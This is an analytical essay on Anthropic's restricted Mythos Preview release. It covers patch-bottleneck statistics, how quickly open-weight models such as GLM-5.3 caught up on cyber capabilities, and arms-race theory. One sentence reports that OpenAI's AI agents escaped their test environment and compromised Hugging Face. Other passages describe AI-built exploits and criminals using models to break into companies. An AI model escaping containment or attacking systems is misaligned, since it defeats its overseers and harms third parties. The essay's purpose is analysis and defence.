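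Relative to their earlier records, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterward than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. If they switched to other vendors' code because Glasswing firms had become harder to compete with, some of the benefit of restricted access went to firms without it.

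The effect is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code, it is about one fewer flaw per researcher in that code every two years. Some of the decline may also be part of a downward drift that began in 2025.

These researchers were also not typical of everyone searching the code. While they reported fewer flaws to the Glasswing firms, newcomers reported about four times as many as before. Other outsiders, as well as the firms' own teams, may have found flaws that established researchers would otherwise have reported. Mosk did not measure bounty payments, so the study does not show whether the move cost researchers money.

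### From a finding to a patch

Anthropic has published figures on the stages before a flaw reaches the public catalogue. In May it said that most of its partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic network, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

By October, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check these totals, which also do not show how many flaws have been fixed.

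Mozilla's Firefox results are more informative because they include repairs. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Still, the fixes show that a well-organised team can repair hundreds of flaws in one release.

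Open-source projects have moved more slowly. The table tracks the flaws that Anthropic's own scans found, from discovery to patch. The May column includes only flaws rated high or critical, while the November column includes flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May, high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
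| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | About 6,000 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws in May as high or critical, so the model had overrated about three in ten. Anthropic said few flaws had been patched partly because most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, and it expected many more patches soon. Yet the patched share fell from 14% in May to 12% in November. Many of the November reports were probably recent too, because Anthropic's public ledger nearly tripled between September and November.

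VulnCheck reports far fewer patches, 217, only 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs his own smaller AI scanning service, so both have a commercial interest in the comparison.

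VulnCheck also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If the duplicates are flaws that others also found, rediscovery is frequent, but some may be flaws that Anthropic reported twice.

### The question of false alarms

In April, Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether the thousands of findings helped maintainers or mostly created extra work, since a maintainer has to investigate a false report before dismissing it. A reader's comment on Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) raised the same concern about smaller models, saying they often report a flaw in code that has already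 been patched.

Anthropic has since answered part of the objection. Its figures imply a false-alarm rate of 9.4% in May and 5.8% in November among the findings that people had checked. But checked findings made up only about 17% of the total in November, as Cornelißen points out, and the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if it is a duplicate or the maintainer chooses not to fix it. This is a fair way to measure whether the model recognises real defects, but it overstates how many reports are useful to a maintainer.

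Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has had a much worse experience. In May he spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and found only one flaw, of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck.

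Curl is only one project, and its code has had unusually close scrutiny, so its results cannot establish the overall rate. But Stenberg's figures show that a particular maintainer's experience can differ greatly from the average. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what Cornelißen quotes as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. For those flaws, the project has in effect given up the embargo that coordinated disclosure depends on.

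### Why patching is the bottleneck

On 8 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It said partners had found many vulnerabilities, but finding them had become the easier part of the work.

A model can search a thousand projects at once, but much of the work that follows still needs people who know the software. When a flaw is in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then have to design, test and release a patch that does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

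Anthropic tried to ease its part of the bottleneck in October with OSS Scanner, the free service that lets open-source projects request scans. Maintainers can choose to receive findings before anyone at Anthropic has checked them. This gets reports out faster but, as Poireault describes, leaves the checking to maintainers. Careful checking seems to help get flaws fixed, at least on a small scale. Cornelißen says his service verified and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that 80% now have a fix.

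Large companies have more engineers but face the same problem. In *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, a ProPublica investigation, Dudley and Burke (2026) found that Mythos Preview was identifying flaws in Microsoft's products faster than the company could fix them. In April, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to the version republished by Techdirt. At a meeting in mid-May, a Microsoft manager told engineers to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up.

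Microsoft concentrated on the two most serious categories of flaws and planned to deal with "moderate" ones later. This is normal practice, but it is riskier when a model can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, said Microsoft might be underestimating that risk. Microsoft replied that its assessments had long accounted for such combinations.

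AI can speed up repairs too, especially where a company controls its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed from open-source repairs to customers fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers. But The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches still need review because they can introduce new flaws.

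Even a good patch protects users only after it is installed, which takes many companies weeks or months, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). Mosk's data end when the vendor or Linux distribution releases the fix, so they cannot show how much safer users became.

Better models also keep adding to the work. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks developed with an unreleased model. One took control of Chrome after a single click, another got past Android's lock screen, and a third took over a Linux machine without any action by its user. The other two targeted Safari and Windows. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had all had access to Mythos Preview since the spring.

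## How long a restricted capability stays out of reach

The rest of the world matched Mythos Preview somewhat later than the Microsoft manager's date of 31 May. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

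How closely restricted release resembles responsible disclosure depends partly on how long it keeps a capability from attackers. If the delay is shorter than the time users need to get and install patches, it protects few of them. If it is just long enough, it works much like a disclosure embargo. A delay of years would give the firms with access a lasting advantage over everyone else. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* suggests that organisations unable to defend themselves may move to cloud services run by a few companies with early access. These organisations might be safer there, but they would depend on those companies.

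### How a capability spreads

Rival developers may reach the same level independently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen. Anthropic's closest competitor was therefore only weeks behind. This did not necessarily help attackers, because OpenAI also controls who can use its models. Open-weight models are more dangerous in this respect because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access.

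A company can also imitate a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Restricting a model makes distillation harder because outsiders cannot question it freely. But distillation may not explain GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which developed it, was not one of the three accused companies. It attributed the model's gains over its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to further training on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

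Theft and unauthorised access are faster routes. By mid-May at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security, which does not describe what the group did with it. Landolt and colleagues assume in their game model that nothing leaks during the defenders' head start, but that assumption failed within about five weeks. Unauthorised access is still less serious than theft of the model's parameters, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder but could not recall a copied model. Admitting more organisations protects more software, but it also adds employees and suppliers through whom access can leak.

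Some attackers succeed with public models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude identified exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. In a more advanced case, reported by The Next Web and confirmed by Google in May, a criminal used a leading model to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. Safeguards on public models, open or closed, have often failed to stop determined users.

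### Six to seven months, or four

Researchers measure how far open-weight models are behind closed models by giving both the same tests. They then find the earlier closed model that reached the same score and count the time between the two releases.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also found the model similar to Opus 4.6.

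AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Eight months, the middle of that range, was a reasonable assumption at the start of 2026, but it now looks too long. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, estimated a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. NIST estimates about four months for the same model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

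The two figures may differ partly because they are counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before late October is March or April, when Mythos Preview came out. But GLM-5.3 was already two months old by late October. If Epoch AI counted this way, open-weight developers needed only four to five months to catch up with that spring's models, which is close to NIST's figure. The shorter figure is more useful to defenders estimating how long they have.

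The delay is shorter still for general ability. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. General scores are a weak measure of hacking ability, but they suggest that the delay in cybersecurity is unlikely to grow much.

### Why attacks may come sooner or later than the scores suggest

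The delay also depends on which skill a test measures. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but was well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne. GLM-5.3 had thus roughly caught up with the Mythos model of April, but the best closed models had improved further by then.

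Real attackers could do better than these scores. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. These models are also cheap to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts, at least where failed attempts do not raise an alarm.

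Active defenders on real networks also slow attackers down, and a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a Firefox exploit that works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. Attackers also need to own or rent computers able to run a large model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market to supply this computing power, as one already supplies malware and stolen passwords.

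Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. By the end of October he was less confident, after a run of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell, that some people called "Black October", but he still largely stood by his view. Many of the disclosures came from defenders, and the known damage from PHP2Shell was small, so October is not strong evidence against him. But a month or two is too short to show that open-weight models of this class are harmless, since many attacks become known only much later.

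### Aisle's test with smaller models

The security firm Aisle argued that much of what Mythos Preview could do had never been out of reach. Days after Anthropic's announcement, it gave eight smaller models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD, another free operating system. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the flaw. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it completely, another partly, and a third declared the code secure.

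Aisle had first isolated the faulty function and explained what it did. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a whole operating system, where nearly all the code is sound. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that confirming a flaw in code someone has already picked out is much easier.

False alarms make the difference larger. After a reader's challenge, Aisle ran six models three times each on the FreeBSD function before and after the patch. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. At that rate, a search through 10,000 sound functions would produce more than 6,000 false reports. Ordinary code would probably produce fewer, because a patched function closely resembles the faulty one, but a model that detects every flaw is still not much use for searching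 if it also reports many that don't exist.

Fort replies that the system around the model should do this work. Software can divide a large program into pieces, choose those most likely to contain flaws, send them to cheap models and check the answers. Fort says "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Aisle has some evidence for this. Since mid-2025, its system has found more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects, all confirmed by outsiders. But the system used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so these results show that a good system helps but not that small models are enough. Aisle also sells such a system. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced Mythos findings using software to direct Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which supports Fort's point for larger public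 models.

Aisle's evidence is weakest on exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more data than the flaw let an attacker send at once, and Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though several suggested other solutions, which Aisle did not test. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. So a skilled team could probably have found many of the same flaws in April without Mythos Preview. The restriction mainly withheld the ability to search for flaws and write exploits with little expertise, and GLM-5.3 made much of that ability public in August.

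### Are a few months enough?

Uren argued in June that open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos pointless. He said these models already helped experts find flaws and organise attacks, and that ordinary criminals did not need the best model. He also thought developers could not reliably tell attackers from defenders. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to stop relying on restrictions and prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

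Uren is probably right that restriction cannot last, but an embargo is also temporary and is still useful if it gives people time to patch. He also accepted that attackers could not yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that same week that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used the time before GLM-5.3 to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is a good reason to think the delay was useful, at least for the flaws that were patched in time.

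The table shows how soon defenders must find a flaw after they get the model if users are to be safe before attackers catch up. It allows 63 days for installation, as Landolt and colleagues do.

| Time to produce the patch | Latest discovery, 4-month delay | 6.5-month delay | 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview and patched by May) | Day 45 | Day 121 | Day 166 |
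| 71 days (PHP2Shell) | Too late from the start | Day 64 | Day 109 |
| 90 days (the usual disclosure deadline) | Too late from the start | Day 45 | Day 90 |

A four-month delay is therefore long enough to deal with a serious flaw if defenders find it in the first six weeks and fix it quickly. Mozilla could work at that speed, but many volunteer projects could not. Old equipment that will never receive a patch stays vulnerable however long the delay is.

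Patching has also become riskier since August. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to visit a web page. Restricting Mythos for longer cannot prevent this, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3. Developers can only shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

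Once attackers have an equal model, restricting the original mostly hurts defenders without access to it. Saxe made this complaint in June, when GLM-5.2 was already public and many defenders could not use Mythos. The complaint was premature then, because GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.3 made the complaint much stronger. Anthropic opened its programme to more security teams a week after it announced that comparable models had arrived.

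## What an arms race is, and whether the AI companies are in one

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and Z.ai did so within about four months. People often call this an arms race, though scholars of war use the term more narrowly. If the companies really are in one, none of them can safely hold back alone, and a company that restricts a model's release may be trying to gain an advantage over a rival. If they are instead competing to sell a dangerous product, a government could set rules for all of them, as it does for other dangerous goods.

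### Rivals, weapons, build-up and response

In "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results" (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive build-up of weapons in peacetime by two states or alliances, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. Armed states nearly always replace and improve their weapons, often with their neighbours in mind, so Barry Buzan and Eric Herring reserve the term in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998) for periods when rivals invest at or near their limit. Together, these definitions require rivals to build up weapons faster than normal, each in response to the other.

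Response is the hardest condition to establish because a build-up can have other causes. Buzan and Herring point out that a state may keep buying weapons because its arms industry and armed forces benefit from the orders, or because science keeps making better weapons possible.

Huntington also distinguished races in numbers from races in quality, in which each side tries to invent a better kind of weapon. He thought races in quality were less likely to end in war because a new invention tends to restart the contest before either side gains a lasting lead. AI companies compete mainly on quality, and their leads have been short so far.

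### Richardson's equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described mutual response mathematically. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two similar rivals, they change over time *t* as follows:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = kx − ay + g*

Here *k* is how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and *g* is how strongly it is driven to arm regardless of what the rival does. If both sides start with equal armaments, they stay equal, and each equation becomes *dx/dt = (k − a)x + g*. Armaments settle at *g/(a − k)* when *a* is larger than *k*, and grow faster and faster when *k* is larger. In this example both sides start at 10 and *g* is 10.

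| Year | Stable case (*k* = 0.5, *a* = 1) | Runaway case (*k* = 1, *a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 345 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 4,432 |

Growth alone does not show that rivals are responding to each other. If each side ignores the other (*k* = 0) and *a* is 0.5, the result is the same as in the stable column. The two cases differ only when one side disarms. Its rival then settles at 10 instead of 20 if it was responding, but still reaches 20 if it was not.

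For AI companies, *x* could be spending on new models and *g* the wish to sell subscriptions or cure diseases. Rising spending at every company is therefore weak evidence of an arms race. The other companies' response when one holds back would be more informative. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its AI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. It paused again in September. Both pauses were too short to show how Anthropic or Google would respond to a real halt.

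### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its safety make the other less safe, so the other arms too. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

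A fixed fortress can't be used to invade, so states that can defend themselves with fortresses can become safer without alarming their neighbours. A state that buys tanks instead gives its neighbours reason to suspect that it plans to attack. The security dilemma is worst where attack is easier than defence and the same weapons are used for both.

A model that finds software flaws is dual use, which puts it in the harder category. But the services a company builds on it can be mainly defensive or mainly offensive. A patch is purely defensive, a scanning service that returns flaws with suggested fixes is mostly defensive, and a model that writes exploits on request is much less so. Restricted release can therefore ease the dilemma if the company provides mainly defensive services, though outsiders still have to trust the company about what it does with the full model.

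AI companies don't fear attack by one another, but they face a similar problem when deciding how cautious to be. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI may hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has responded by staying at the front and competing on safety. But another strong model from Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whatever its motive for building it.

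### Three contests with one name

"Arms race" can refer to at least three contests in AI, which have different participants and could end in different ways.

| Contest | What the participants want | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | Security, military and economic power | A treaty, a war, or one side giving up |
| Between companies | Customers, investment, the most capable model | Several can prosper, or one may pull far ahead |
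| Between attackers and defenders | To break into systems, or to keep intruders out | No obvious end while people keep writing software |

Only the contest between states fits Huntington's definition without adjustment. The contest between attackers and defenders is lopsided, because a patch hinders attackers but doesn't threaten them.

The same decision can also have opposite effects in different contests. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Microsoft, it helped a defender against attackers, but it also strengthened its own position with a large customer, which gave OpenAI a reason to offer something similar.

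### A race for a prize

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI development as a race for a prize, in which the winner takes everything and the contest ends. They called it an arms race, but the teams in their model want to finish first and gain nothing from building a stockpile.

Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

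Suppose two teams both know that one leads by *Δ*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s(1 − e)*. If it cuts its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, it wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s − Δ*. Cutting safety is therefore better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than *Δ/e*, so the leader has to limit its own safety to *Δ/e* to stay ahead. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

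| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A close race is the most dangerous kind in this model. More surprisingly, information raises the chance of disaster on average. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

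The companies' actual contest is less extreme. A company in second place can still sell its AI models, and there is no agreed finishing line. The race model becomes more realistic if the first company to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. This possibility, usually called recursive self-improvement, worries both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other researchers have warned against the label. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race can encourage haste and discourage cooperation even if no race is under way. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021) that military spending on AI did not meet the scholarly definition and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worried that competing militaries would be tempted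 to skimp on testing. His objection to the label is weaker now, because a model that breaks into computers is closer to a weapon than most AI was in 2021.

### Do the companies meet the definition?

Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly rivals, but it is less clear that they build weapons. GPT-5.6-Cyber writes programs that a thief could use, but OpenAI supplies it for defence and authorised testing, and neither company uses its models to attack the other. A state becomes less secure when its enemy gets a better missile. OpenAI may lose customers when Anthropic gets a better model, but its own computers may become safer if Anthropic's partners use it to repair software that OpenAI runs.

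There is some evidence of an unusually fast build-up. OpenAI has published figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even if the pattern is real, slow improvement in pretraining before GPT-5.3 doesn't mean slow progress overall, because most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training.

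The companies also say that competition affects how they behave. Amodei writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes AI's risks more acute. OpenAI argues that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These statements are useful evidence because executives know what drives their own decisions, but the statements also support the companies' requests for rules that bind everyone.

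### One week in April

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it is tempting to see the announcement as a countermove.

OpenAI's model was probably not a reaction to Glasswing. OpenAI's access programme was older than Glasswing, and seven days is very little time to train, test and prepare even a modified version of a public model. GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview's closest competitor, came out later that month and was probably not a reaction either. Both companies had been working towards similar models for months, as Buzan and Herring's technological explanation would predict.

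The timing and wording of the announcement look more like a response, since OpenAI criticised choosing defenders centrally just after Anthropic published its list of partners. OpenAI may well have had the product nearly ready and brought the announcement forward, though only its internal records could confirm this.

Imitation is easier to see over the following months, when each company adopted the other's form of restriction. OpenAI delayed a whole model, Astra, over its hacking abilities, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Anthropic replaced invitations with tiers and applications, which OpenAI already had. Rivals in an arms race copy each other's weapons, so this copying of restrictions is some evidence that the companies are not only in an arms race.

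### What a company gains and loses by restricting a model

A company that withholds a model gains a reputation for caution, which may appeal to governments and to customers such as banks. It also gets to know large organisations well. Anthropic offered Glasswing members $100 million in credits, enough to buy four trillion input tokens at the programme's prices. The members used the credits on their own critical code, and some will presumably pay to continue once the credits run out.

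Restriction also saves computing power, because a few dozen organisations need far less than the general public. The price of Mythos Preview suggests that the model was expensive to run, so a shortage of computing power could help explain the decision in April. But it cannot explain the later restrictions on Fable 5, since answering only the riskiest requests with an older model saves little computing power.

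However, a company that restricts release loses sales to everyone it excludes, and has fewer users to report faults and unexpected uses. It loses most when a rival sells something similar, because excluded customers can buy that instead. Competition therefore pushes companies to end restrictions early, while the income and dependence that Commey describes encourage them to continue. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how far ahead the company is.

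### The charges of marketing and gatekeeping

Critics suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise them, and Anthropic had a motive to do so. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a September response to Amodei's essay, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aisle's tests of smaller models and Stenberg's experience with curl also give the critics some support.

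Withholding a model does not prove that it is dangerous. A company with a disappointing model would lose few sales by calling it dangerous and withholding it, and outsiders could not check the claim. Anthropic's claim is credible mainly because of AISI's tests, Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Mosk's comparison of firms with and without the model.

This evidence rebuts the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. It reveals little about the company's motive, since Anthropic could have been both worried about the danger and pleased with the publicity. The size of the danger matters more than motive in judging whether the restriction was justified. Motive becomes more important when a company decides when to end a restriction, because outsiders then depend on its judgement.

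The charge of gatekeeping is harder to answer, because Anthropic decides which security firms may use its best model while its own Claude Security competes with some of their products. OpenAI's decisions about Daybreak Red also affect which testing firms can offer the most advanced services. Both companies now publish criteria, which makes favouritism easier to spot, and having power over these firms doesn't mean they have abused it. But OpenAI's own policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), says that AI companies "largely set their own rules" for the greatest risks and calls this a system of private governance. Lehane wants Congress to replace this system with mandatory national requirements.

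### Does restriction slow the race or hide it?

Restricting a model's release can slow rivals slightly by making distillation harder, and it leaves the developer with less income to spend on the next model. But the developer can keep training and use the withheld model in its own research. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited who outside the company could use Mythos Preview, but this did not limit how quickly Anthropic built a successor.

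Restricting releases also makes progress harder to see. OpenAI's pretraining figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the best model it has released in the same series. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes to report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

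According to "Racing to the Precipice", secrecy of this kind might reduce the danger, because the teams in its model take fewer risks when they know less about each other. Real companies, unlike those teams, can agree to slow down, but such an agreement is worth little if secrecy keeps anyone from checking it. Secrecy may also lead a company to assume the worst about its rivals.

Withholding also lets unused capability accumulate, which researchers call an overhang. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that release delays create an overhang, as do most other ways of slowing AI. When the delay ends, the public and attackers may get several months of progress at once. For software security, the delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to patch vulnerabilities.

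### From calls for restraint to a proposed limit

Slowing the race would require limits on what companies build, and support for such limits grew during 2026. In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei called for slower progress days later, and Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

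At the end of September six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On 22 November Pachocki proposed, more specifically, that companies agree on common limits that no model may cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They still credited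 competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The average of −ln *p* over the passage is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

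In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

### Kaplan's reply

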